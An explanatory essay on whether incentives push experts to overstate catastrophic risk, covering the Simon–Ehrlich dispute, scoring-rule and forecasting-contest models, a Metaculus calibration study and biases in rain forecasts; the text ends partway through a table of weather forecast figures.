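# Do incentives reward pessimistic forecasts of catastrophe, and do they bias expert risk estimates?

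## What does it mean to say that incentives bias forecasts of catastrophe?

Forecasts of catastrophe are estimates of the probability that harm will reach the scale of a society or of all humanity. They concern dangers such as famine, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Critics have long said that experts gain attention, standing and money by predicting disaster, and that this makes their risk estimates too high. Others reply that experts who warn of disaster often suffer for it, and that whole industries profit when the public stays calm. Researchers can measure parts of this dispute, such as what funders pay for and whose probabilities match events. But evidence that someone has an incentive to exaggerate a danger does not prove them wrong, since they may still be right about it.

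The economist Julian Simon gave the charge its best-known form in *Resources, Population, Environment* (1980), published in *Science* with the subtitle "An Oversupply of False Bad News". He rejected the claim that population growth was exhausting resources, spoiling the environment and making the world poorer. He cited figures to argue that the world's supply of arable land was increasing, food and energy were becoming less scarce, basic measures of environmental quality in the United States were improving, and population growth had caused no long-run damage to living standards in the aggregate data. His chief opponent was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s (Dahl, *Population Equation*, 2005). According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026), Simon called Ehrlich and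 his colleagues "false prophets" and in 1980 challenged them to a bet on the prices of raw materials.

"Oversupply" is an economist's word. It implies that somebody produces bad news, somebody buys it, and the trade is profitable. Simon spent much of his later career describing that trade, and he counted research grants among the producers' incentives. His essay *The Population Establishment, Corruption, and Reform*, from about 1988, reproduces a 1984 letter from an officer of the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which wanted money for a study of population, resources and the environment. The officer wrote that the group might as well stop the project if it felt diffident about "the malign consequences of rapid population increase", and that a footnote should dispose of Simon and his few allies. One committee member left in protest, and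 the association got its grant. Simon also blamed academic publishing. He argued that each discipline has only one or a few journals that confer legitimacy, so the majority can ignore an unconventional view that appears anywhere else.

Simon thought the press and its readers created demand for frightening forecasts. In the conclusion of *The Ultimate Resource*, his main book on the subject, he observed that such forecasts get television and print coverage more easily than reassuring ones. He added that organisations that raise money to fight a danger do not always disband when it passes, and that joining an environmental cause is a quick way to gain a reputation for high-mindedness. In *Hoodwinking the Nation*, he argued that people accept bad news more readily than good, and that most people think too well of the past and too badly of the future.

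In *The Ultimate Resource*, Simon gave seven reasons why people expect scarcity, and some of them have nothing to do with incentives. One is that the idea of a fixed stock is simple and fits everyday experience with larders and wallets. Another is that the costs of a growing population come immediately and the benefits later. An honest person with nothing to gain could overestimate scarcity for either reason, so a forecast that turns out too gloomy does not by itself show that incentives biased it.

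### Forecasts, warnings and bias

Here, a forecast is a statement of how probable an event is, ideally with a date by which anyone can check it, such as "there is a 20% chance that the river floods this town before 2035". A warning is advice to prepare, such as "raise the levee". A warning can be sound even when the event is unlikely. Suppose the flood would cost the town 100 million dollars and a higher levee, at 5 million, would prevent it. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss is 20 million, four times the price of the levee, so the warning is sound even though the flood probably won't come by then. If 2035 arrives without a flood, that is no evidence against the warning and very little against the forecast.

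Simon accepted something close to this. In a 1996 article the physicist Bob Park asked him whether the doomsayers' warnings might have helped to improve the environment. Simon answered in *Resources and Population* that people who warn against real trouble do help, and that he did not criticise people whose warnings were mistaken unless they were wilfully ignorant or dishonest. He objected to forecasts that their makers knew were exaggerated or false.

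The usual standard for judging forecasts is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred different days is well calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them. A single day can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated, so calibration is hard to assess for forecasts of catastrophes, which are rare, and especially of human extinction, which nobody would survive to record.

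Bias therefore has to be defined without reference to the outcome. A forecast has alarmist bias if its stated probability of harm is higher than the available evidence supports, and reassurance bias if it is lower. Suppose a volcano has begun to rumble, and the only evidence is that one in ten past episodes of this kind ended in an eruption. A volcanologist's forecast of 40% would show alarmist bias and a forecast of 1% would show reassurance bias, whether or not the volcano erupts. Bias is easy to identify here because everyone accepts the one-in-ten figure. When a danger has no precedent, people disagree about what the evidence supports, and an accusation of alarmist bias may mean little more than that the accuser's own estimate is lower.

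Critics who want an outside comparison often turn to superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments. In these contests, organisers score people's probabilities on questions such as whether a president will leave office by a certain date. Superforecasters may know little about the subject they are asked to forecast. If specialists put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and superforecasters put it at 1%, the gap alone does not show which group has misjudged the evidence, though it may raise the suspicion that the specialists have an alarmist bias.

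### Four routes from incentive to bias

Incentives could push published estimates too high in four ways. Critics tend to run them together, though each would leave different traces.

Experts may publicly state a higher risk than they believe. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider is the usual example. Simon quoted him as saying that scientists must "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. In a reply published by the American Physical Society (APS), Schneider objected that Simon had taken part of a 1989 magazine interview badly out of context. He wrote that he had been deploring soundbite science, because nobody gets enough time in the media to give all the caveats or describe all the plausible threats. Even on Simon's reading, a remark about a temptation is little evidence of how many scientists give in to it. A gap between experts' public and private estimates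 would be better evidence. Researchers could compare the estimates experts sign with those the same experts give anonymously or in internal correspondence, or could pay them for accuracy and see whether their estimates drop. If the anonymous estimates are higher than the public ones, the experts have been playing the danger down.

Experts may also come to sincerely believe the forecasts they are rewarded for making. An anonymous survey would not detect this bias, because their private estimates would have shifted along with their public ones. Simon leaned towards this view of the population field. He said he was not suggesting a conspiracy and wrote of "a consensus of belief that leads to a concert of action". Detecting the bias would require estimates from the same people before and after they received a grant or a job, compared with estimates from similar people who received neither. A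 funder that awarded grants by lottery would provide the cleanest comparison.

Simon had nothing of that kind. He collected his cases from documents that happened to reach him (a friend on the committee showed him the Mellon letter), and he said he could not offer a systematic investigation. He also reported a fact that counts against the idea that money biased researchers' conclusions. Few if any studies paid for by population organisations had found evidence that population growth harms economic performance in the long run, which surprised him given the incentives. If his description is right, the money affected which questions researchers asked more than what they concluded. By his count, an official inventory of federal population research in 1980 listed three projects on the consequences of population change, worth 221,000 dollars out of 33 million for social and behavioural science.

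Simon's own career is also a small piece of evidence. His *Curriculum Vitae by Subject* lists articles from 1968 to 1974 on how to market birth control and then, from 1976, many works on the benefits of population growth, a position for which he knew of no institutional funding. His views seem to have moved away from what grants supported. But one case proves little, because others who changed their views and received no funding may have left the field without a trace.

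A third possibility is that people who are already worried are more likely to enter the field, and nobody changes their mind. Suppose that among a thousand equally well-informed graduates, 100 put the chance of some disaster at 20% and 900 put it at 1%, for an average of 2.9%. If fifty from each group go on to study that disaster, the average among these hundred specialists is 10.5%, more than three times as high, though everyone has reported their honest opinion. This is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from who joins a group or whose view reaches the public. Researchers could look for it by asking people for their estimates before they choose a career, and by following up those who considered the field but stayed out and those who joined and left. But if the worried graduates were worried because they had looked harder at the problem, the specialists' average would be the better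 estimate.

Finally, the public may hear alarming forecasts but not calm ones. This selection can make a field look more alarmed than its average member is. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017) reproduces a story from the journalist Ronald Bailey, who proposed a book debunking environmental scares to his editor in 1992. The editor promised to publish it and said that they would both make some money, but that a book predicting the end of the world could have made Bailey rich. This is one editor's hunch about sales, retold by an author with a case to make. A proper test would compare all the forecasts in a field, published or not, with those that newspapers quoted and publishers bought.

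Evidence for one of these routes can be useless as evidence for another. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, a review of the historian Paul Sabin's book about Simon and Ehrlich, repeats Sabin's finding that Ehrlich and his wife Anne won more than a million dollars in prizes in the 1990s, while Simon's university salary shrank after inflation. But Ehrlich had published his gloomiest predictions in 1968, so the prizes cannot explain why he believed them, though they might help explain why people kept listening to him.

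### Why a motive does not refute a forecast

The same dispute has arisen over AI. In one survey, specialists gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters did, and commenters online argued about why. One suggested that only people who already rate the danger above some threshold become AI safety researchers. Another replied that selection could also lower the average estimate among forecasters, because any who came to rate the danger that highly may have left for safety research. The second commenter was also baffled by talk of giant financial rewards, since anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find many better careers. The response was that safety researchers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high.

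These last two claims can both be true. Pay may be a poor reason to enter the field but still give people already in it a reason not to conclude that the field is unnecessary. The strength of that reason depends on what a researcher would lose by leaving. Another commenter pointed out that people in AI safety tend to have skills other employers want, so they should be only mildly afraid of losing their jobs. Losing status is a more plausible worry, because a reputation as an expert on one danger does not transfer to a new employer as easily as programming skill does.

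The most useful objection in the exchange was that the explanation is too easy to vary. The same reasoning would show that AI developers' risk estimates are too low, because developers profit when the public thinks the risk is low. The argument would also apply unchanged to nuclear war or climate change. The commenter granted that motivated reasoning exists and may account for part of the gap, but asked for evidence that it does so in this case.

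An expert's motive to raise the alarm can make her warning weak or worthless as evidence of danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is unreal. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and an expert then says that it is. If she would say so 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not, her statement triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, and the listener should move to 25%. If she has a strong motive to raise the alarm, she might still say so 90% of the time when the danger is real, but also 80% of the time when it is not. Her statement then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and the listener should move to about 11%. If she would say it no matter what, the listener should stay at 10% but has no reason to go lower. The exception is a listener whose 10% already came from other experts with the same motive, who should discount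 their testimony as well.

When Simon was the target, he recognised that attacking a critic's motives or state of mind doesn't refute his argument. He complained that opponents dismissed critics like him as paranoid, embittered by failure or addicted to contradiction, and to the first two charges he replied, "even if true, so what?" The researchers whose grants he had just described could give the same reply. Simon's critics made the incentive argument against optimists. *How They Lie, Part 1* describes a "Good News industry" that has sprung up to make money by telling people that the problems are imaginary. A reviewer in Green Left's *A state of selective optimism* supposed that writing feel-good books was "probably very rewarding". According to the Breakthrough Institute, Sabin thought a ready audience had encouraged both Simon and Ehrlich to make dramatic claims.

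Simon had an answer to the objection that incentives can bias forecasts in either direction. In *The Ultimate Resource* he argued that special-interest groups often alert the public to a coming shortage, while nobody has an equal stake in convincing people that a resource has better long-run prospects than they think. If so, incentives would push mostly toward pessimism. But he did not measure the opposing pressures, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the existence of companies that sell the resource or pollute while extracting it.

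His 1980 article did not need the claim, because it used data on land, prices and pollution to argue that the bad news was false. A theory of why people kept producing it could come afterwards. The theory becomes a problem when people use it in place of data. In that same conclusion, he wrote that one scare after another recycles the same rhetoric, and his examples included global warming, acid rain and the ozone layer. But the ozone layer was thinning and the planet was warming, even though researchers in those fields, like the forecasters of famine, had grants to win and newspapers eager to quote them.

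## When does it pay to forecast more danger than one believes?

Grants and newspaper coverage give a forecaster a reason to exaggerate only if she gets more of them by overstating the danger than by reporting what she believes. That depends on how other people reward forecasts. Statisticians and economists have worked out a forecaster's best response to several kinds of reward, and under the simplest kind she never gains by exaggerating.

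### The Brier score, with and without a weight

The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event the probability G, she pays (1 − G)² if it happens and G² if it does not. Suppose she believes the probability is p. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G² = (G − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so she cannot change it. The term (G − p)² is zero when she reports her belief and grows as her forecast moves away from it in either direction. If she believes 5%, her expected penalty is 0.0475 if she says 5% and 0.07 if she says 20%. She does best by reporting her belief even if she cares only about her score, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

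But journalists, employers and commissions of inquiry often look harder at forecasts after a disaster than after a quiet year. Suppose the penalty therefore counts w times as much if the catastrophe happens. The forecaster now wants to minimise

wp(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G².

The slope of this expression with respect to G is −2wp(1 − G) + 2(1 − p)G. Setting it to zero gives her best report:

G = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

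If her true belief is 5% and w = 5, the formula gives 0.25/1.20, or 20.8%. Her expected penalty is 0.198 if she forecasts 20.8% and 0.228, about 15% higher, if she honestly forecasts 5%.

The weight can also be smaller than 1. An official whose superiors mostly punish false alarms might face w = 0.2. With the same 5% belief, her best report would be 0.01/0.96, or 1.04%. The formula therefore produces alarmist bias when w is above 1 and reassurance bias when w is below 1. In the limiting case of human extinction, w is zero because nobody would be left to penalize a missed warning, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would always report 0%.

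The formula is easier to read in odds, because the weight multiplies them. A belief of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which w = 5 turns into 5 to 19. For rare events, this multiplies the probability by almost w, so a belief of 0.1% becomes a report of 0.5%. A belief of 50% rises only to 83%. Since catastrophes are mostly rare, a given weight inflates their forecasts by the largest proportion.

A different proper scoring rule would not help. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use a 1982 result by the statistician Dennis Lindley: if a proper score counts more under one outcome than under another, it stops being proper. The reason is simple. A forecaster who believes 5% and faces w = 5 has the same incentives as one who believes 20.8% and faces no weight, and every proper score tells the latter to say 20.8%. (Hoga and Lehmann's own weight comes from impatience, since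 forecasters who prefer early payoffs care more about events that could happen soon.)

Some audiences may reward alarm itself, whether or not the disaster comes. If a forecaster who believes the probability is p receives a bonus of k times the reported probability G on top of the ordinary Brier score, the best report is p + k/2. With k = 0.1, a forecaster who believes 5% says 10%. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, include a directional reward in their model of economic forecasters and find that forecasts shift in the direction the audience prefers, and shift further as the reward grows. Their examples are mostly of optimism, such as company managers who benefit when the market thinks well of the firm. The reward can favor either direction, so anyone using the model to explain pessimistic forecasts has to show that the audience rewards pessimism.

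### The forecaster's dilemma

As w grows without limit, the best report approaches 100%. People create an unlimited weight whenever they examine forecasts only after disasters, because the calm cases then count for nothing. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, gave the problem its name. Under this practice, they wrote, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They pointed to the attention that economists received for having predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08, and to the Italian court that in 2012 convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people. (The scientists won their appeal.)

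A simulation demonstrated the dilemma. It drew 10,000 values of a quantity with an average of zero, which one can picture as the height of each year's worst flood relative to normal. Three imaginary forecasters predicted each value. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, which accounted for a third of the variation. The "unconditional" forecaster always predicted zero. The "extremist" had the same information as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

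| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but the smallest of the three forecasters' errors when only the extreme cases are counted. The same reversal occurred when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and Lerch and colleagues evaluated them with proper scores.

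*Beyond the record* (2026), a paper on AI weather forecasts, contains a short proof that even an ideal forecast looks too low after an extreme event. An ideal forecast is an average over all the outcomes, high and low, that the evidence leaves open. An evaluator who keeps only the high outcomes raises the average outcome without changing the forecast, so the forecast falls short even though nobody made a mistake.

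This misleads more when events are harder to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the simulated quantity highly predictable, the perfect forecaster scored better than the extremist even among the extreme cases. The extremist scored better only when chance played a large part. The researchers say economic and earthquake forecasts are likely to be affected, and many other catastrophes are probably no easier to predict.

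The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models' forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The most accurate model over the whole period allowed the size of economic shocks to change over time. When they scored only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total, a cruder model that assumed shocks of constant size scored better. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, they got the absurd result that all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

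No scoring formula can fix an evaluation that uses only the years with floods, because those years contain no false alarms. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of flooding before each of three floods and 5% in every other year, while another said 90% every year. Their forecasts differ only in the calm years, so any formula that uses only the flood years must give them the same score. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) has an invented example of a group whose model had predicted "10 of the last 3 large-scale floods" and who left the false alarms out of their evaluation. Lerch and colleagues concluded that arguably the only remedy is to consider every available case.

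Evaluators can still emphasize extremes if they also score the calm cases. One method, the threshold-weighted score, gives extra weight to part of the scale, such as all flood levels above three metres, whatever level the water then reaches. A forecaster who gives a high probability to four metres is still penalized when the river stays low. In the simulation, this score again ranked the perfect forecaster ahead of the extremist (0.018 against 0.575, where lower is better). *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses it to evaluate a weather forecasting system for the same reason.

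Statisticians disagree about how useful it is to give extreme outcomes extra weight in a score. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) defends weighted scores for users who care about only one part of the scale, since a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. Lerch and colleagues found that these scores were seldom better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad. They also found that when the record contains few or no extreme events, the forecaster who gave such events the least probability gets the best weighted score, which favours reassuring forecasts.

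To avoid the dilemma, Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends that evaluators group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, never by what happened. For example, an evaluator could collect all the years for which a forecaster gave a financial crisis a probability of about 10%. If she is well calibrated, about one in ten of those years should have had a crisis. If a forecaster said 90% every year, all the years without a crisis would fall in the 90% group and count against his calibration. Tichy adds that evaluators should announce the procedure beforehand, so that forecasters know exaggeration won't improve their evaluations.

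A forecaster can pass this test with little skill. One who gives the long-run average every time is calibrated but provides no information about any particular year. Marinovic and colleagues cite a theorem by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster with no knowledge can achieve almost perfect calibration over a long enough series if she randomises her forecasts in the right way. The test also helps little with rare events, since an evaluator learns almost nothing from ten annual forecasts of 1% and no catastrophe.

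### Competing for attention

So far the forecaster has been scored on her own, but newspapers usually publicize the economist who came closest. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters competing for that publicity. In the model, all forecasters have the same information and agree on the probability of every outcome. A forecaster's pay falls with the size of her error and rises with the publicity she brings her employer. The publicity has a fixed total value, shared among everyone who named the correct outcome.

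Forecasters all announce the average expected outcome if employers care only about accuracy, but their forecasts spread out if employers care only about publicity. Suppose a hundred economists agree that next year has a 60% chance of normal growth, a 30% chance of slow growth and a 10% chance of recession, and that those who forecast correctly split a prize of publicity. If all of them forecast normal growth, each has a 60% chance of a hundredth of the prize. One who switches to recession has a 10% chance of the whole prize, which is worth over sixteen times as much on average. Others switch too, until no one can gain by switching, which happens when sixty forecast normal growth, thirty slow growth and ten recession. Laster and colleagues proved more generally that the distribution of forecasts matches the probabilities that everyone privately agrees on.

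All hundred forecasters hold the same view, but a newspaper reader would see ten pessimists and suppose that the profession was divided. If the 10% had been the chance of a boom, there would have been ten optimists instead, so the contest produces varied forecasts without favoring pessimistic ones.

The average forecast becomes biased toward catastrophe if the prize for correctly predicting a disaster is larger than the prize for correctly predicting a normal year. Laster and colleagues gave every outcome the same publicity value, but their argument can be extended to unequal prizes. If a correct forecast of catastrophe is worth w times as much as a correct forecast of calm, and catastrophe has probability p, forecasters switch predictions until the share predicting catastrophe is wp/(wp + 1 − p). With p = 5% and w = 5, about 21 forecasters in 100 predict catastrophe, compared with 5 if the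 prizes were equal. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias, because it comes from how many people predict catastrophe.

Real forecasters also know things their rivals do not. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) models forecasters who have both a shared expectation and private evidence. If the shared expectation is 2% growth and one economist's own evidence, which is just as reliable, points to zero, her honest forecast is the midpoint, 1%. In a contest where the closest forecaster wins the prize and ties split it, she does better to go lower. Her probability curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a slightly lower forecast is almost as likely to be right, and it is further from her rivals' forecasts, which cluster around 2%. When everyone reasons this way, her forecast settles at about 0.76%. A colleague whose evidence pointed to 4% would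 forecast 3.24% instead of an honest 3%.

Each forecaster therefore exaggerates her private evidence, forecasting more danger than she believes if it is alarming and less if it is reassuring. Marinovic and colleagues show that in this model the exaggerations cancel out, so forecasts are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average.

### Fear of being wrong alone

Other forecasters care less about winning than about looking competent, which makes their forecasts more alike. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn. Each is either smart or dumb, and nobody, including the manager, knows which. Smart managers tend to receive the same information, even when it is misleading, while dumb managers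 receive noise. If the second manager contradicts the first, observers suspect that at least one of them is dumb. If she agrees and both turn out to be wrong, it looks more like bad luck, so she copies the first manager's decision.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, found that managers can herd even if smart managers do not receive the same information. The first manager's choice is evidence about the investment. When that evidence outweighs the second manager's own contrary evidence, she is more likely to be right, and therefore to look smart, if she copies the first.

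Neither version favours pessimism, because cautious colleagues repeat the view of the first prominent expert on a new danger whether she is alarmed or calm. Outsiders may then count a dozen agreeing experts as a dozen pieces of evidence when they have little more than one.

In a second model in Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2004 paper, forecasters do not copy anyone in particular but still shift their forecasts toward what everyone already expects. The economist whose private evidence points to zero growth honestly expects growth of 1%. If she forecasts 1%, the market can work out that her evidence pointed to zero, and she expects it to conclude that her evidence was off by a full point. She would rather the market believe her evidence pointed to 1%, so she forecasts 1.5%, as an honest economist with that evidence would.

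This works only if the audience trusts the forecast. Once the market expects shading, it stops taking the numbers at face value, and in equilibrium the economist can convey only whether her evidence was above or below the shared expectation, not by how much. Her forecast is then unbiased but less informative than an honest one.

Most forecasters presumably want both to win a prize and to have a good reputation. Marinovic and colleagues combined the two motives and found that strong competition leads to exaggeration and strong concern for reputation leads to caution. Forecasts are honest only at one exact balance between the two.

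The effect of reputation also depends on whether forecasters know how good their own information is. In the basic model they don't. If they do, a bold forecast signals confidence, and concern for reputation can lead them away from the consensus.

Incentives also depend on whether anyone will see the outcome. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody ever could, forecasters who cared only about reputation and did not know their own ability would repeat the shared expectation. Experts on dangers decades away are close to that situation, since few employers will wait that long to judge them. If these experts also gain nothing by standing out, in theory they will stay near whatever their field already believes, whether its estimates are high or low.

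### What the models assume

All these results assume a forecaster who knows how others will reward her and calculates her best response. The Brier score example also assumes that she attaches no value to honesty. If she dislikes misstating her belief, so that reporting G when she believes p adds a penalty of (G − p)², her best report falls from 20.8% to 13.6% for a true belief of 5% and w = 5. A stronger dislike of misstating her belief, or colleagues who would notice, would lower it further. The formula gives the best-rewarded report, but we would need to observe experts to learn how many would make it.

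The contest and reputation models also assume that a forecast cannot change the event. That is reasonable for one economist's forecast of next year's growth, but a town that hears a flood warning may raise its levee and prevent the flood, which leaves the forecaster with a false alarm on her record. The models further assume that the outcome becomes known, usually within a year or so. This holds for growth figures but not for most catastrophes.

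A reader who knew a forecaster's weight w could undo the distortion by dividing the reported odds by w, which would turn 20.8% back into 5%. But forecasters don't publish their weights, which may differ even between two people in the same field. A television pundit whom viewers remember for one correct prediction of disaster might face a weight of 5, and a civil servant who has to justify every evacuation might face 0.2. If both believed the probability was 5%, the pundit's best report would be twenty times as high as the civil servant's.

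## Do forecasters shade their forecasts where outcomes can be checked?

If a forecaster has reasons to exaggerate danger and acts on them, the events she gives a 30% chance will happen less than 30% of the time. Researchers can detect this across thousands of forecasts, but not from a single one. They have looked for it in forecasts of world events, rain and economic growth, where the outcome is usually known within days or a few years.

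### Rewards that arrive with the event

Hoga and Lehmann showed that an impatient forecaster can gain by overstating a danger, even if nobody in her audience prefers bad news. Suppose a volcanologist must estimate the probability of an eruption in the next two years. If the volcano erupts in the first year, people see at once who forecast it. If it stays quiet, nobody can confirm a low forecast until the two years are over. An impatient volcanologist will care more about how her forecast looks after an early eruption, so she has a reason to raise her estimate.

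Their simplest model divides time into two periods. Let p be the forecaster's true probability that the event happens in either period, q the probability that it happens in the first, and r the extra value she places on a score that arrives one period sooner. Under the Brier score, her best report is

G = (p + qr)/(1 + qr).

Suppose the volcanologist thinks the eruption has a 10% chance of coming in the first year and a 10% chance of coming in the second, so p is 20% and q is 10%. If she values a score 50% more when it comes a year sooner, r is 0.5 and her best report is 0.25/1.05, or 23.8%. If r is 0.1, which is closer to an ordinary interest rate, her best report is 20.8%. If the volcano cannot erupt in the first year but p is still 20%, q is zero and her best report is 20%.

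Hoga and Lehmann also proved a theorem about forecasts of when an event will happen. The forecaster states, for every future date, the probability that the event will have happened by then, and the score adds up her squared errors over all the dates. If she gets her score when the event happens and values later scores less, her best report is at least as high as her true belief at every date. Suppose she is certain that the event will happen within twenty years and thinks it is equally likely at any moment in that period. Her true probability that it happens within five years is 25%, but if she discounts the future by 5% a year, her best report is 35%. As her impatience grows without limit, her best report approaches putting all the probability on the earliest possible date.

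The incentive favours whichever answer could be confirmed first, which is not always the alarming one. Germany could drop out of the 2018 World Cup weeks before the final but could not win it before then, so an impatient forecaster would understate Germany's chances. The same forecaster would overstate the chance of a catastrophe, because it can strike on any day but its absence can be confirmed only at the deadline. The pessimism remains if the question is reworded to be about survival. If someone asks whether a ceasefire will survive until 2030, only its collapse can be confirmed early, so an impatient forecaster will put the chance of survival too low.

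### The Metaculus test

Hoga and Lehmann tested their theory on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, mostly for reputation points awarded soon after the outcome is known. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. In 775 of them, the answer was due on a fixed date. One asked whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 were open-dated, meaning that a "yes" could come at any time but a "no" only at the deadline. One of these asked whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. Impatience should inflate forecasts on the open-dated questions and not affect forecasts on the fixed-date ones.

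The main analysis covered 202 active forecasters, who had made about 215,000 forecasts in total. Their fixed-date forecasts were close to calibrated over the whole range, while their open-dated forecasts were consistently too high. For example, events they gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time if they were fixed-date and 17.1% of the time if they were open-dated.

The two kinds of question also differ in topic. Elections were the subject of 25% of the fixed-date forecasts and 3% of the open-dated ones, while geopolitics was the subject of 4% and 15%. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts so that both groups had a similar mix of topics. They also compared each person's fixed-date forecasts with the same person's open-dated forecasts, in case different kinds of people chose different questions. For each person, they fitted a straight line relating how often events happened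 to the probabilities that person had given.

With both controls in place, the line for open-dated questions had a slope 0.129 lower (standard error 0.012). Events that happened 30% of the time received an average forecast of 32.9% if their date was fixed and 36.4% if it was open. For events that happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% for fixed dates and 79% for open ones. The difference in slope was 0.131 without the topic weights, 0.124 with only each person's first forecast on a question, and 0.115 with only the last.

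The standard error is probably too small because the 202 people were answering the same questions. A war that did not break out counted against all of them, so their records are not 202 independent pieces of evidence. Weighting by topic reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The larger doubt is whether impatience caused the gap. Most open-dated questions ask whether something new will happen before a deadline, and people may expect too much change. Television weather forecasters seem to do this. In a small student project described in UC Davis' *Weather watchers*, most of five Sacramento-area broadcasters expected bigger changes in the weather than occurred. A forecaster with this habit would overrate open-dated events even if she received her points at the deadline or received none.

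Hoga and Lehmann concede that they cannot distinguish impatience from a mental bias that accompanies open-dated questions. Their best evidence against the bias explanation comes from 197 further questions that could resolve early only as "no". Forecasts on these were somewhat too low, as the theory predicts, and a general tendency to expect change would not obviously produce that result. But the pattern was less clear than on the other questions, and the researchers could not apply their full set of controls because most of the 197 concerned sports competitions.

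The size of the gap is also hard to explain by impatience alone, so some of it probably comes from sincere overestimation. Forecasters inflated the odds of open-dated events by a factor of about 1.2 when the true frequency was 30% and about 1.6 when it was 70%. Suppose that the events which happened came six months before their deadlines, on average. This assumption favors the impatience explanation, since half the forecasts had less than four months to run. Even so, a forecaster would have to value one reputation point today the same as 1.4 points a year from now in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their data understate the incentive, because many forecasters prefer to be honest or don't notice that they could gain by exaggerating. If so, the forecasters who did respond must have been even more impatient.

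An experiment could settle the matter by giving two groups the same open-dated questions and scoring one group when the event happens and the other at the deadline. Impatience would inflate only the first group's forecasts, while a tendency to expect change would inflate both groups' forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is also to score everyone at a fixed date, but forecasters of distant dangers might then wait decades for their scores.

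### The chance of rain

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found that The Weather Channel, an American television and internet company, overstated the chance of rain in some of its forecasts, even though weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right. They collected 169,163 of its forecasts for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006, made up to nine days ahead. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

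The average same-day forecast gave a 23.2% chance of rain, and it rained on 18.0% of those occasions. From April to September the gap was wider, at 26.2% against 17.6%. The same-day figures are hard to interpret because the researchers collected the forecasts late in the morning and had to discard any rain that had already fallen. The next-day forecasts don't have this problem, and they were still 3.4 percentage points too high on average.

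The best-known explanation is that viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sun. They blame the forecaster if they get soaked after hearing there was a 5% chance of rain, but don't complain if they hear 20% and stay dry.

The pattern of errors fits that explanation only in part. A forecaster whose Brier penalty counted 4.3 times as much on rainy days would forecast a 20% chance of rain when they believed the chance was 5.5%. But the same forecaster would forecast 81% when they believed it was 50%, and The Weather Channel's forecasts in the upper range were accurate. If its staff were shading their forecasts for the audience, they did so only when rain was unlikely.

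Bickel and Kim suggested a more mundane cause. The company's meteorologists edited the description of the weather rather than the probabilities, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then changed the numbers as little as needed to match. A dry forecast could carry any chance of rain up to 29%, and the software seems to have treated all values below that limit as nearly equivalent, which would explain why the errors were concentrated among the low probabilities. Some of the excess also arose without any human forecaster. Meteorologists rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts were 5.2 points too high on average. The seven-day forecasts were 1.5 points too low.

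A comparison with the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, came three years later. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from the Weather Service, The Weather Channel and a third provider at 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. These are the averages for the next day:

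| Forecaster and season | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Weather Service, April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| The Weather Channel, October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| The Weather Channel, April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% |

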